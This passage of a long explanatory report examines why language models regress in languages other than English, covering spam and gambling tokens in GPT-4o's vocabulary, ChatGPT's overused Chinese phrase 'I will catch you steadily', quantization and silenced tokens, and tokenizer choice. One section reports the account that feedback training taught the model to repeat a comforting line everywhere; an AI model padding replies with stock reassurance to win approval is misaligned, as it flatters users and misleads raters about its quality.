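The vocabulary gives some support to the polluted-data theory, because byte-pair encoding turns frequent strings, including spam, into tokens. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined the vocabulary that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o and still used for GPT-5. It covered tokens with more than two Chinese characters, since single characters rarely show what they were used for. For example, 毛 ("wool") and 片 ("film") are harmless separately, but 毛片 means a pornographic film.

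Six experts with doctorates in fields such as Chinese linguistics and computer science classed 219 of the tokens as adult content, 459 as online gambling and 95 as other kinds of spam, such as unauthorised game servers. One of the gambling tokens is 天天中彩票, the phrase in the forum reports, so GPT models can write the whole slogan in a single step.

The abstract of the published paper puts pornography and gambling at "more than 23%" of GPT's long Chinese tokens, but the paper's own table implies 41%. The two categories make up 678 tokens in the table, and its percentages imply a total of about 1,660. Another version of the paper has "more than 40%" in its abstract. The total number of long tokens also differs between the versions, with over 3,500 in one and over 1,600 in the other. With the larger total, the share would be about 19%. The count of 678 is the same in both, so it is the safer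 figure to use.

The researchers then asked models to explain or repeat each phrase. For comparison, they also tested GPT-4-turbo, whose older vocabulary has none of these tokens.

| Model | Vocabulary | Explained ordinary phrases (%) | Explained flagged phrases (%) | Repeated ordinary phrases (%) | Repeated flagged phrases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | Older | 86.1 | 72.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
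| GPT-4o | Newer | 88.0 | 43.7 | 96.0 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | Newer | 90.2 | 46.2 | 96.7 | 51.7 |
| o3-mini | Newer | 89.0 | 30.7 | 89.6 | 33.1 |

Copying a short phrase is one of the easiest tasks for a language model. GPT-4-turbo did it every time, while GPT-4o failed with almost half of the flagged phrases. Few users would have encountered this regression, because few ask a chatbot to repeat gambling slogans. GPT-4-turbo builds the phrases from smaller pieces it has learned well, whereas GPT-4o receives each phrase as one token, which it may never have learned to use properly. The two models differ in other ways too, but the tokens are the most likely cause, because GPT-4o did much worse on flagged phrases than on ordinary ones. The GPT-5.2-Chat user had a similar problem when ChatGPT treated its own gambling text as gibberish, and the user had to ask Gemini for a translation.

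*Problematic Tokens* (2024) attributes poorly learned tokens to a mismatch between the text used to build a model's vocabulary and the text used to train the model. If the first contains more spam than the second, the vocabulary includes tokens that rarely appear in training.

Zhang and colleagues think these tokens were common in the first stage of training, which uses huge amounts of web text, but absent from the later stages, which teach the model to answer questions. To check this, they looked at a Chinese news site in mC4, a public collection of web text. The articles were normal, but spam filled the top and bottom of the page, and one lottery phrase appeared 67 times. A model trained on such pages learns that one gambling phrase tends to follow another.

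The forum reports fit this second account somewhat better. GPT-5.2-Chat produced a chain of more than a dozen gambling and adult phrases, as expected if the model had learned to associate them. It would not have learned such associations for a token that hardly ever appeared in its training data.

**From token numbers to training data.** OpenAI does not publish its training data, so Zhang and colleagues tried to infer how much spam it contains. Frequent strings enter the vocabulary first, so a low token number suggests a frequent string. They used public collections of text, in which they could count every token, to fit a curve of the form

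frequency ≈ *A* × *i*^*B*,

where *i* is the token's number and *B* is negative. For mC4, the method estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted. A manual check found 2.14%, so the estimate was too high by almost half, though of the right order.

The researchers then applied the method to the Chinese name of a Japanese adult-film actress, which is token 185,946 in GPT-4o's vocabulary. They estimated that pages related to her made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training text. When they mixed such pages into a public dataset at that proportion and built a new vocabulary, her name became token 181,497. This is close to its position in GPT-4o's vocabulary, so the estimate is possible, but the researchers acknowledge that it remains a guess about OpenAI's data. A vocabulary also reflects only the sample the developer used to build it.

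Their claim that her name occurs about 2.6 times as often as 您好 ("hello") is harder to accept. The greeting is token 188,633, a number only 1.4% higher than that of her name. If *B* were near −1, as is usual for word frequencies, the curve would put the two frequencies within about 2% of each other.

This evidence does not settle the cause. OpenAI's models have had these tokens since 2024, but the insurance customer's trouble began in a particular week. Something else must have made the tokens more probable, whether in the newer models, the software or the way customers use tools. The researchers also put the phrases into the prompt, but the forum users had not typed them. The researchers did not count how often a model writes such phrases unprompted, and they did not test tool calls. They confirmed that GPT-5 shares the vocabulary, but the forum reports concern GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. A study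 of Chinese tokens also cannot account for the Armenian, Telugu and Thai text.

A model that makes an error can output a complete lottery slogan because the slogan is a single token in its vocabulary. This does not explain why the error happens at a tool call. OpenAI could test whether the 678 tokens cause the errors by blocking them and repeating the faulty requests. If the tool calls then worked, the tokens would be a cause, but if the model wrote some other nonsense in the same place, they would be only a symptom.

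The stray 极 in DeepSeek's output needs a different explanation, because 极 is an everyday character. The researchers' detector also flagged only 17 tokens in the vocabulary of DeepSeek-V3 and R1, none of them as gambling-related.

### "I will catch you steadily"

A program can search an English reply for 极 or a tool call for lottery slogans, but a fault made up of correct words in the right language is much harder to detect automatically.

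To reassure its Chinese users, ChatGPT tells them 我会稳稳地接住你, which Wilkins, writing in Futurism, translates literally as "I will catch you steadily". According to WIRED's *ChatGPT Has 'Goblin' Mania in the US* (2026), the phrase comes up so often that it has become a joke on the Chinese internet. Index.vn's *ChatGPT's 'I will catch you' line unsettles millions of Chinese users* reports that Zeng Fanyu, a 20-year-old programmer in Chongqing, started an open-source project to make fun of it. When Zeng asked ChatGPT to write code for the project, the chatbot told him that it would catch him too. OpenAI evidently knew about the phrase by April, when it released a sample picture from its new image model that showed one of its researchers looking disappointed that the AI had learned it.

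The phrase is written entirely in Chinese characters, its grammar is correct, and a frightened person might welcome it. The problem is that the model uses it too often and in the wrong contexts. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) define a verbal tic as a recurrent expression that is "only weakly tied to local communicative need". The phrase fits that definition well when the model offers to catch a user who has asked for computer code.

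The phrase may be a translation from English, according to one hypothesis in WIRED's article. "I've got you" is short and natural in English, and a model that learned polite conversation mostly from English might carry the expression over into Chinese, where it sounds long-winded. Chinese linguists have noticed other English patterns in chatbots' Chinese, such as too many prepositions. Nobody has published a direct test of the hypothesis. A fairly easy one would be to check whether "I've got you" turns up in English replies to the same requests, as it should if the phrase is a translation.

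Max Spero, whose company Pangram makes software that detects AI writing, offers another explanation. Developers train a model by giving it feedback on its replies. A person who sees one comforting reply may rate it highly, and can't mark it down for using the same line as a thousand others. The model then learns to use the line everywhere, which Spero calls "mode collapse".

The other Chinese phrase that ChatGPT is well known for repeating, 砍一刀 ("help me cut it once"), fits Spero's account better than the translation hypothesis. It is a marketing slogan of PDD, the Chinese shopping company that owns Temu. The slogan originated in Chinese, so it cannot be a clumsy translation from English. The two phrases could, however, have different origins.

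At about the same time, ChatGPT began overusing the word "goblin" in English. OpenAI audited how often its models used the word and traced the habit to a reward in training. This makes it more plausible that feedback also caused the Chinese phrases, but they may have a different cause.

The goblins were also much easier to measure. "Goblin" is a distinctive word that rarely belongs in an answer about work or health, so a simple search finds most of the unwanted cases. The central word of the Chinese phrase, 接住, is an ordinary verb for catching things, so a search for it would also count replies about baseball. A search for the whole sentence would miss slight rewordings. Chinese also doesn't put spaces between words, so counting them requires deciding where each one ends. Wu and colleagues warn that lists of typical AI words made for English work poorly for Chinese for reasons like these.

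They propose measuring a tic with two rates. The first is the share of replies that contain the expression at all. The second is the share in which someone judges at least one use unnecessary or inappropriate:

incidence = (replies that contain the expression) / (all replies)

unwarranted incidence = (replies with an unwarranted use) / (all replies).

Suppose that 60 of 1,000 Chinese replies contain 接住. Ten are about sport, five comfort someone in distress, and 45 answer requests for recipes or code. The incidence is 6% and the unwarranted incidence is 4.5%. A program can calculate the incidence, but people who read Chinese and understand what the user wanted must judge which uses are unwarranted. In a before-and-after comparison, they should not know which model wrote which reply.

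Human judgment is also needed because people use many of the same expressions as the models. Wu and colleagues describe an argument on the Chinese social network Weibo about a type of contrast that ChatGPT overuses. One writer mocked it with invented examples, and another replied that ordinary human prose is full of it and that readers should judge whole passages.

A model can also complete a task correctly but write bad Chinese. In September 2026, users of a Chinese programmers' forum praised some of the technical work done by DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash but complained that it coined strange expressions and wrote convoluted sentences.

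Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements for the newest models in any language. The phrase "I will catch you steadily" plainly annoys Chinese users, but no one has published counts of it from before and after a particular release. It is therefore not yet possible to say which version of ChatGPT introduced it, or whether later versions have made the problem better or worse.

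## Experiments on compressed models

Quantization compresses a finished model by storing its weights, the numbers it learned in training, with fewer bits. Unlike a new release, it changes only one thing, so when researchers ask the model the same questions before and after, any consistent difference comes from the compression.

### How rounding can favour English

Most open models come with 16 bits per weight. The simplest way to get down to *N* bits is to divide each weight by a fixed step and round to the nearest whole number. Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, give the step as

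step = (largest weight, ignoring signs) / (2^(*N*−1) − 1).

Four weights might be 0.70, 0.34, −0.12 and 0.04. With 4 bits the step is 0.70 / 7 = 0.10, so the software stores the whole numbers 7, 3, −1 and 0. When the model runs, it multiplies them by the step and gets 0.70, 0.30, −0.10 and 0. With 8 bits the step is only 0.0055, and no weight changes by more than 0.003. With 3 bits the step is 0.23, and 0.34 and −0.12 become 0.23 and −0.23. A single large weight makes the step larger for all the others, so many 4-bit methods give each group of 128 or so weights its own step.

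More careful methods also account for how the model uses its weights. They run sample text, called calibration text, through the model and round the weights in a way meant to keep the results for that text close to the original model's. One popular method, GPTQ, rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to make up for the error so far. Another, AWQ, finds the weights that the model multiplies by the largest values when it processes the calibration text, and scales them up before rounding so that they lose less precision.

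A small example shows how English calibration text could harm Korean. Suppose part of a model uses the weights 0.34 and 0.04. English text multiplies both by 1 and adds the results, giving 0.38, while Korean text multiplies the first by 1 and the second by −1, giving 0.30. Simple rounding to one decimal place turns the weights into 0.3 and 0, which lowers the English result to 0.3 and leaves the Korean result unchanged. GPTQ, calibrated on English, also rounds the first weight to 0.3 but adds the missing 0.04 to the second, making 0.08, which rounds to 0.1. The English result is then 0.4, closer to the original, but the Korean result falls to 0.2.

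| Text | Original result | Simple rounding | GPTQ with English text |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Korean | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The adjustment cuts the English error from 0.08 to 0.02 but raises the Korean error from 0 to 0.10. Real models have billions of weights, and languages share many of them, so finding out how much this matters requires an experiment.

In *Calibrating Beyond English*, Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett (2026) compressed Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits using calibration text in various languages. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles in ten languages (lower means the model predicts the text better). With the GPTQ compression method and English calibration text, perplexity in Igbo, a Nigerian language, was 12.7. It fell to 9.7 when the calibration text was divided equally among the ten languages. English perplexity also fell slightly, from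 8.3 to 8.2.

The choice of text mattered much less with AWQ, where the same switch took Igbo from 7.8 to 7.7. Most samples in a single language other than English also gave better average results than the English one. With GPTQ, however, a Swahili sample gave worse results than the English one in all ten languages, including Swahili. Chimoto and colleagues suggest that the Swahili text produced too narrow a range of values inside the model, so the method did not account for larger ones.

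Comparisons with the uncompressed model are less reliable in this experiment. The AWQ copy calibrated on English had a lower perplexity than the original in six of the ten languages, which is odd because compression discards information.

One experiment on a much larger model found no significant effect of calibration language. Borgersen and Goodwin (2025), in *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance*, compressed Llama 3.3 70B from 131 GB to between 23 and 38 GB. They used the same text in English, Norwegian or Malayalam to decide which weights to store with more bits. The versions calibrated on Norwegian or Malayalam did not differ significantly from the English-calibrated one on questions in English or Norwegian. However, the multiple-choice part allowed only a single token per answer, so it could not detect clumsy Norwegian. The statistical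 test compared the calibration texts with one another, which leaves open whether compression itself harms Norwegian more than English.

### What human raters noticed in 2024

Marchisio and colleagues made the first broad comparison of compressed models across languages. They tested four models from the company Cohere, with 8 to 103 billion weights, in up to 23 languages. They ran each model with its original 16-bit weights and with 8-bit and 4-bit versions of those weights.

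Automatic tests showed little damage to the largest model when it was compressed to 4 bits. Its average score across knowledge questions, mathematics, translation and a check of the reply's language fell by 1.7% in Japanese and 0.3% in French. The researchers report larger drops in a human evaluation, 16.0% for Japanese and 16.6% for French. Native-level speakers compared replies from the original and compressed models to 150 difficult prompts, without knowing which was which, and chose the better reply to each prompt.

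The human and automatic percentages measure different things. The human figure is

(win rate of the compressed model − 50) / 50,

so a drop of 16% means that the compressed model won 42% of the comparisons instead of an even 50%. It does not mean that its Japanese was 16% worse. Converting all the human results for this version back into win rates makes them easier to read.

| Language | Difficult prompts (% won by the 4-bit model) | Easier prompts (% won by the 4-bit model) |
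|---|---|---|
| French | 41.7 | 45.3 |
| Japanese | 42.0 | 51.3 |
| Spanish | 47.7 | 49.3 |
| Korean | 47.7 | 46.0 |
| English | 46.3 | 45.0 |

With 150 prompts, chance alone can move an even split by up to about 8 points, so the Japanese and French results on difficult prompts are barely larger than chance could explain. On easier prompts, the Japanese raters slightly preferred the compressed model. The table supports the claim that people noticed damage the automatic tests had understated, but it is weak evidence that compression harms other languages more than English, because English had the lowest win rate on the easier prompts.

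The automatic tests give better evidence that compression affects languages differently, but the difference depends on the model. When the researchers compressed the 35-billion-parameter Command R to 4 bits, its score on school mathematics fell by 2.2% in English, by 13.1% on average in five other languages, and by 17.3% in Chinese. With the 103-billion-parameter model, the score fell slightly more in English than in the other languages (4.4% against 3.0%). A cruder 4-bit method on that model lowered scores by an average of 0.7% in languages written in Latin script and 1.9% in those written in other scripts.

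Compression barely affected which language the models replied in. The largest model replied in the user's language 99.2% of the time both before and after 4-bit compression. The check used to measure this identifies the language of whole lines, so it could easily miss a single stray character, such as the 极 that appeared in one user's copy of DeepSeek-R1 and that the user blamed on quantization.

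### Perplexity at 3 bits, and an attempt to repair it

For *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026), Thomas tested harsher compression, reducing two models of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to 3 bits with GPTQ and 128 samples of English calibration text. Perplexity rose in all nine languages he tested, but much more in some than in others. The results for Qwen include a correction that he then trained for each language except English.

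| Language | Original perplexity | At 3 bits | Increase | With correction | Share of the loss recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13.7 | 18.6 | 1.35 times | – | – |
| French | 10.0 | 16.4 | 1.64 times | 14.0 | 38 |
| Russian | 5.9 | 12.5 | 2.12 times | 8.7 | 57 |
| Japanese | 11.3 | 34.2 | 3.04 times | 18.2 | 70 |
| Korean | 8.0 | 27.9 | 3.49 times | 13.0 | 75 |
| Arabic | 8.0 | 34.9 | 4.37 times | 13.7 | 79 |

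Perplexities can't be compared directly across languages because the tokenizer splits each language into pieces of different sizes, but their relative increases can. Llama showed a similar pattern, with perplexity rising by a factor of 1.39 for English and 3.65 for Arabic.

The correction leaves the compressed weights alone and adds a small term to the output of each layer (one stage of the model's calculation):

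corrected output = *W*ₓ + ½ *AB*ₓ,

where *W*ₓ is what the compressed weights produce from an input *x*, and *AB*ₓ is what two narrow tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, produce from the same input. Each language has its own tables, which Thomas trained on 256 samples of text in under 20 minutes. They add 0.12% to the size of the model per language. The software has to know which language the user is writing in to select the right ones.

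Thomas reports that the correction recovered 70–83% of the perplexity loss for languages in non-Latin scripts. His results include 57% for Russian on Qwen, so the range should start lower.

The models regained much less of their ability to answer questions. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen's accuracy in Korean fell from 50.0% to 28.1% at 3 bits, and the correction raised it only to 35.9%. Across the eight languages other than English, the correction closed 28% of the accuracy gap on Qwen and 17% on Llama.

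English accuracy also fell, from 64.7% to 41.8%, a slightly larger drop in percentage points than in Korean. But guessing among four options scores 25% on average, and the compressed model kept about 42% of its lead over guessing in English and only 12% in Korean.

Some of the perplexity recovery may come from the model getting better at predicting web text, rather than from repair, because the correction was trained on the same kind of web text used in the perplexity test. The experiment did not give the uncompressed model the same extra training, so it could not separate the two effects. A single correction trained on four languages together did almost as well on average as separate ones (64.6% recovery against 65.4%), though Arabic did 9 points better with its own correction and French did 16 points worse.

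The benefit shrank in a larger model. On Qwen2.5-7B, the corrections closed only 8.5% of the accuracy gap, although Korean still gained 4.7 points.

### Losses without any calibration text

English calibration text cannot explain every uneven loss, because some compression methods use no calibration text. One such method, nf4, rounds weights to 16 fixed levels. *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (Soualhi, 2026) tested nf4 on small versions of Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 in eight languages, using MMLU-ProX Lite, a set of ten-choice questions on academic subjects. The table lists accuracy before and after compression for six of the languages.

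| Language | Gemma 4 E2B (%) | Gemma 4 E4B (%) | Qwen 3.5 2B (%) | Qwen 3.5 4B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 57.3 → 52.4 | 65.5 → 61.2 | 50.3 → 44.9 | 66.0 → 66.2 |
| Chinese | 39.6 → 39.5 | 54.4 → 50.3 | 44.9 → 36.4 | 61.9 → 58.3 |
| Russian | 51.4 → 44.7 | 58.5 → 52.9 | 23.6 → 7.5 | 61.2 → 62.8 |
| Arabic | 36.9 → 36.2 | 48.6 → 37.2 | 34.7 → 27.2 | 55.4 → 52.7 |
| Hindi | 49.2 → 44.9 | 56.8 → 52.9 | 1.0 → 0.5 | 3.6 → 1.5 |
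| Swahili | 35.9 → 30.4 | 49.2 → 42.0 | 11.1 → 1.2 | 29.9 → 23.0 |

Averaged over the four models, English lost 3.6 points and the other seven languages lost 5.1. The difference is much smaller than one might expect from the perplexities at 3 bits, and no language did consistently badly. Arabic lost 11.4 points on the larger Gemma model but only 0.7 on the smaller one. Russian lost 16.1 points on the smaller Qwen model and gained slightly on the larger one.

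Random guessing would get about 10% of answers right, so wrong choices alone don't explain a score of 1%. Soualhi found in the logs that the compressed models often wrote something other than one of the permitted options. The fall in Russian from 23.6% to 7.5% may therefore be partly because the models became less able to answer in the required form. Reasoning mode, which the study switched off, could have helped them recover.

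Qwen's Hindi scores were below chance even before compression, so they provide almost no evidence of a regression. They reflect an earlier problem, perhaps with the test's answer format. A model that scores 55% in Arabic is unlikely to know so little in Hindi that it would have done better by guessing.

### Tokens that can never score highest

*Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs* (Pappalardo, 2026) examines which tokens a compressed model can still choose, rather than how well it answers test questions. A token's score is the product of the hidden state *h* and the token's list of numbers *e*. A token is "silenced" if no possible *h* gives it the highest score. Software that always takes the top-scoring token will never write a silenced token, whatever the prompt.

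A real model represents each token as a list of hundreds of numbers, but a list of only two can be drawn as a point on paper. In this example, four tokens are at the corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the Korean token 커피 ("coffee") is just outside the right edge at (1.1, 0.2). If the hidden state is (1, 0), 커피 scores 1.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.1. The two right-hand corners score 1 and the two left-hand corners score −1, so 커피 has the highest score.

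Rounding every coordinate to a whole number leaves the corners where they are but moves 커피 to (1, 0), halfway between the two right-hand corners. For any hidden state (*a*, *b*), those two corners score *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, and 커피 scores their average, *a*. An average cannot be higher than both numbers, so 커피 can tie for the highest score but never have it alone.

The same argument works with any number of tokens and dimensions. The convex hull of a set of points is the shape that a rubber band would make if it were stretched around them. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of the points that define it:

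*e* = *λ*₁*e*₁ + *λ*₂*e*₂ + …, where no *λ* is negative and they add up to 1.

Its score is the same weighted average of the other tokens' scores, and therefore never exceeds the highest of them.

In practice, silencing usually happens in a simpler way, when rounding makes two tokens' lists identical, so the tokens get the same score for every hidden state. Rare tokens are most at risk because they get little training, so their lists stay short and close together. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, about 1,400 such lists form a tight cluster even before compression. A Thai token's list typically has a length of 0.30, compared with 0.46 for the whole vocabulary.

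This model lost 27% of its Korean tokens, 23% of its Thai tokens and 0.3% of its Latin-script tokens. These percentages count every token lost in at least one of the compressed versions, which ranged from 8-bit to 2-bit, so any single version may have lost fewer. The results for the 8-bit version, a much more common setting, were quite different.

| Script | Tokens in the vocabulary | Silenced at 8 bits |
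|---|---|---|
| Latin | 94,739 | 12 |
| Chinese | 25,514 | 89 |
| Arabic | 3,974 | 22 |
| Korean | 3,594 | 0 |
| Thai | 2,550 | 550 |

Even the loss of 550 Thai tokens did no measurable harm. Accuracy on a Thai reading test went from 32.1% to 35.3%, a difference that could be chance. Pappalardo also searched Wikipedia articles in 34 languages and found that the tokenizer never used any of the silenced tokens to encode the articles. Most of the Thai ones did occur as strings inside longer words, but the tokenizer had split those words in other ways. A model can likewise write a word without its usual token by using smaller pieces, so losing 27% of Korean tokens is very different from losing 27% of Korean words.

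The clearest harm appeared in GPT-2, an old model, on English text. When compressed to 3 bits, it could no longer rank 70 numeric tokens first, including single digits. In 400 documents, Pappalardo found 52 places where the original model correctly chose a digit that the compressed model could no longer rank first. However, GPT-2 had already deteriorated badly at 3 bits, so few people would want to use that version.

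Many products would not be affected in quite this way. Chatbots often draw at random from the leading tokens, so a silenced token can still come up. Silencing also happens only when the final table of token lists is rounded, and several compression methods leave that table at 16 bits. The GGUF format, which many people use to run models on their own computers, does round it. Model size is no guide to the risk, since 8-bit rounding silenced 298 tokens in Qwen2.5-7B (196 of them Thai) and none in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

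### From small open models to commercial services

Most of the large losses come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, often at 3 bits or with simple rounding. A larger model can lose much less when it is compressed carefully. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a model with 120 billion parameters, gives average scores on a multilingual knowledge test of 79.35 at 16 bits, 79.21 at 8 bits and 79.37 in a version that mostly uses 4 bits. NVIDIA kept the most sensitive parts, including the output layer, at higher precision. It did not publish scores by language, so gains in some languages could have offset losses in others. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) also reports no average loss for a smaller model at 8 bits.

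However, heavy compression is common in practice. By Pappalardo's count, compressed copies make up at least 20% of Qwen2.5-7B downloads from Hugging Face and 25% of Llama-3.2-1B downloads. The newer Nemotron 3.5 Super also runs in 4-bit form on Text Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

Much less is known about the services that most people use. Companies seldom disclose the precision at which they run a closed model, and they can change it without changing the model's name. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) lists undisclosed quantization among the problems customers should test for when another company hosts a model, but gives no evidence of how often it happens.

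*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compared three methods of detecting a compressed model from its replies alone. For two of the three models tested, none of the methods could reliably detect the 8-bit version. A Korean customer who notices that a service has become worse is therefore unlikely to be able to tell from its replies whether the company has compressed the model.

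## Experiments on new tokenizers and further training

Compression leaves a model's vocabulary unchanged and is meant to preserve its behaviour. A new tokenizer changes the units in which the model reads and writes, and further training is meant to change its behaviour. Either of these updates can help one language and harm another.

### Tokens per word

Researchers often describe a tokenizer's efficiency in a language by the average number of tokens it needs for a word:

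tokens per word = (tokens in a text) / (words in the text).

The Korean phrase 커피 주세요 ("coffee, please") has two words. Suppose an older tokenizer has a token for each common syllable but none for 피, which it splits into three bytes. Suppose a newer tokenizer also has tokens for common sequences of syllables.

| Tokenizer | Pieces | Tokens | Tokens per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 커, three bytes for 피, 주 (with its space), 세, 요 | 7 | 3.5 |
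| Newer | 커피, 주 (with its space), 세요 | 3 | 1.5 |

At these rates, a Korean manual of 30,000 words takes 105,000 tokens with the older tokenizer and 45,000 with the newer one. If the model charges $10 per million tokens and writes 100 tokens per second, writing the manual costs $1.05 and takes 17.5 minutes with the older tokenizer, compared with $0.45 and 7.5 minutes with the newer one. A model that can handle 100,000 tokens at once could read the whole manual only with the newer tokenizer. Changing to a tokenizer that needs more tokens for Korean would make the service slower and more expensive in that language and reduce how much text it could handle at once, even if the quality of each sentence stayed the same.

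Words are an awkward unit for Thai, Chinese and Japanese, which do not put spaces between them. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) also compares the number of tokens for the same sentence in two languages. In the coffee order example, the English sentence takes four tokens, so the ratio of Korean to English tokens falls from 1.75 to 0.75.

Fewer tokens are not always better, because a model has to learn a separate list of numbers for each token, mostly from text that contains it. If a tokenizer splits "dogs" into "dog" and "s", the model can reuse what it has learned about "dog". If "dogs" is a single token, the model has to learn it separately. That is easy for a common word, but a model remains unreliable on tokens that rarely occur in its training text, as GPT-4o did on its gambling-phrase tokens.

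### The same model with different tokenizers

A commercial release usually changes too much at once to show what the tokenizer did. To isolate its effect, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, trained 123 small models with 54 tokenizers. In the main comparison, the models had the same design, the same mix of training text and the same number of training tokens. The researchers then measured how well each model predicted the same sentences in 31 languages:

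bits per byte = −(sum of log₂ p(each token given those before it)) / (number of bytes in the text).

Lower scores are better. Perplexity depends on how many tokens a text is split into, so it cannot fairly compare two tokenizers. The text has the same number of bytes with either tokenizer.

Four of the tokenizers differed only in the languages of the text sample used to build their vocabularies. The table shows how much worse the models predicted text when that sample left out some of the 31 languages.

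| Languages in the tokenizer's sample | Increase when all 31 languages count equally | Increase when text counts in proportion to the training mix |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 0.0386 | 0.0332 |
| The 6 with the most training text | 0.0202 | 0.0003 |
| The 21 with the most training text | 0.0121 | 0.0006 |
| Largest change to expect from chance | about 0.0033 | about 0.0012 |

With the six-language tokenizer, the equal-weight average got clearly worse while the proportional average hardly changed. English, Russian, mathematics and computer code made up 85% of the training mix, so the proportional average mostly measures them. Switching from the six-language tokenizer to the 31-language one improved 30 of the 31 languages, and any change in English was within the margin of chance. A developer who made the opposite switch and tested only in English would have missed the losses in other languages.

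Leaving a language out of the tokenizer's sample made the model's predictions in that language worse in every case. Loss rose by 0.088 bits per byte for Korean and 0.264 for Chinese. A Korean syllable takes three bytes, so the increase is about 0.26 bits per syllable, which means the probability the model gives the correct next syllable is about 17% lower on average (2^−0.26 ≈ 0.83). By the same calculation, the drop for a Chinese character is about 42%.

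Some of this damage comes from the model reading less text rather than from the vocabulary itself. A tokenizer that cuts Korean into more pieces uses up the fixed number of training tokens sooner, so the model reads less Korean. For the typical excluded language, the model read about 18% less text. A developer with a fixed training budget would face both effects together, but combining them makes the damage from the vocabulary alone look larger than it is.

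Meister and colleagues tested whether a language with little training text benefits from a larger share of the vocabulary. They reversed the usual proportions in the tokenizer's sample, so that Tamil, which had the least training text, got the largest share. The model's performance on Tamil worsened by 0.267 bits per byte, more than for any other language. A smaller change, which gave the 30 languages other than English equal shares, also harmed the 15 smallest languages on average in all five pairs of tokenizers they compared.

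They suspect that the models had too little text to learn the added tokens, which is plausible given the quantities. The training mix contained 17 MB of Tamil, which is fewer than six million characters at three bytes each. If the tokenizer had 10,000 Tamil tokens of five characters each, each token would occur about 110 times on average. Word frequencies are very uneven, so thousands of those tokens would occur only a few times.

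Training on the same text two to three times made the problem worse, and repeating a Tamil sentence doesn't put its rare tokens in new contexts. When the researchers used a larger mix with no repeats, Tamil's loss shrank from 0.267 to 0.14. This fits their explanation but does not prove it, and even the smaller loss was well beyond what chance would explain.

**Choosing a tokenizer.** No tokenizer was best for every language, and 16 of the 54 came first in at least one. The choice mattered most for languages with little training text and least for large ones such as Russian and German. The tokenizer with the best overall average was still a good compromise, ranking 11th or better in each of the ten smallest languages.

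Developers can do some of this checking before they train a model. Meister and colleagues used nine simple measurements of the tokenizers, including tokens per word, to predict which of two tokenizers would produce the better average over the 31 languages. They were right 73.5% of the time when each measurement had one value for all languages together, and 89% of the time when it had a separate value for each language.

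A redesigned tokenizer can also reduce token counts where they are high. *Parallel Tokenizers* (2025) describes one for low-resource languages that needed 0.32 fewer tokens per word on average than a conventional multilingual tokenizer. The paper presents this mainly as a saving in computation.

### Typing errors and broken words

Clean test sentences can miss another effect of tokenizers. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about a billion parameters that differed only in their tokenizers. They asked each model 40 easy questions in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish, then repeated the questions with changes such as typing errors. Their measure is

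relative loss = (accuracy on clean questions − accuracy on altered questions) / (accuracy on clean questions).

Noise such as typing and scanning errors caused an average loss of 15% in English and 21% in the other languages. A missing space in the Turkish phrase *gün sayısı* ("number of days") shows how this can happen. Without the space, Llama 3.2's tokenizer splits the phrase into *gü*, *ns*, *ay* and *ısı*. The word *gün* ("day") is no longer a unit, and *ay* happens to mean "month".

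In English, the loss was about the same with Llama 3.2's tokenizer (15%) as with GPT-4o's (16%), but in the other languages it was 24% with Llama 3.2's and 19% with GPT-4o's. This gap is weak evidence because there were so few questions, but a test in English, or one with perfect spelling, would not show a difference like this.

Tokens per word did not explain which tokenizers worked best when the questions were slightly changed. ByT5 was one of the better ones, even though it reads text as single bytes and so needs the most tokens. The best was TokenMonster, whose vocabulary of 32,000 tokens comes entirely from English text. It limits the number of ways the same word can be split, which may be why small changes did less harm, although its model also answered fewer of the unchanged questions correctly.

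### Claude's new tokenizer

The best-documented recent tokenizer change at a leading company came with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. It was the first Claude model with a different tokenizer from its predecessor, as far as Willison could tell in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* (2026). Anthropic told customers that the same input could take 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before, "depending on the content type".

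A Korean customer cannot tell from that range what to expect. Users measured the change in individual languages themselves by sending the same text to both models. stas-in-ops' *opus 4.7* (2026), a blog post, compares token counts in 53 languages. English prose took 31% more tokens than with Opus 4.6, while Russian, Arabic, Hebrew, Hindi, Chinese, Japanese and Korean took the same number. *Claude Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer Made Your Bill 12–27% Bigger* likewise puts the increase for Chinese, Japanese and Korean at only 1%.

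The Decoder reported that the price per token stayed the same after this change, so an English prompt now costs about 31% more to send, while a Korean one costs about the same. This narrows the gap between the languages without making Korean prompts cheaper. For example, a Korean text that used to take 1.5 times as many tokens as its English translation would now take about 1.15 times as many (1.5 / 1.31).

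Anthropic's announcement says the new tokenizer "improves how the model processes text". The token counts cannot show whether this is true. The tokenizer could split Korean text in different places and still produce the same number of tokens. Only a comparison of the two models' Korean answers could show whether their quality changed, and that comparison would also reflect everything else that was new in Opus 4.7.

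### How training in English can affect Korean

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to reduce its average error on a set of examples:

average error = (sum of the errors on all examples) / (number of examples).

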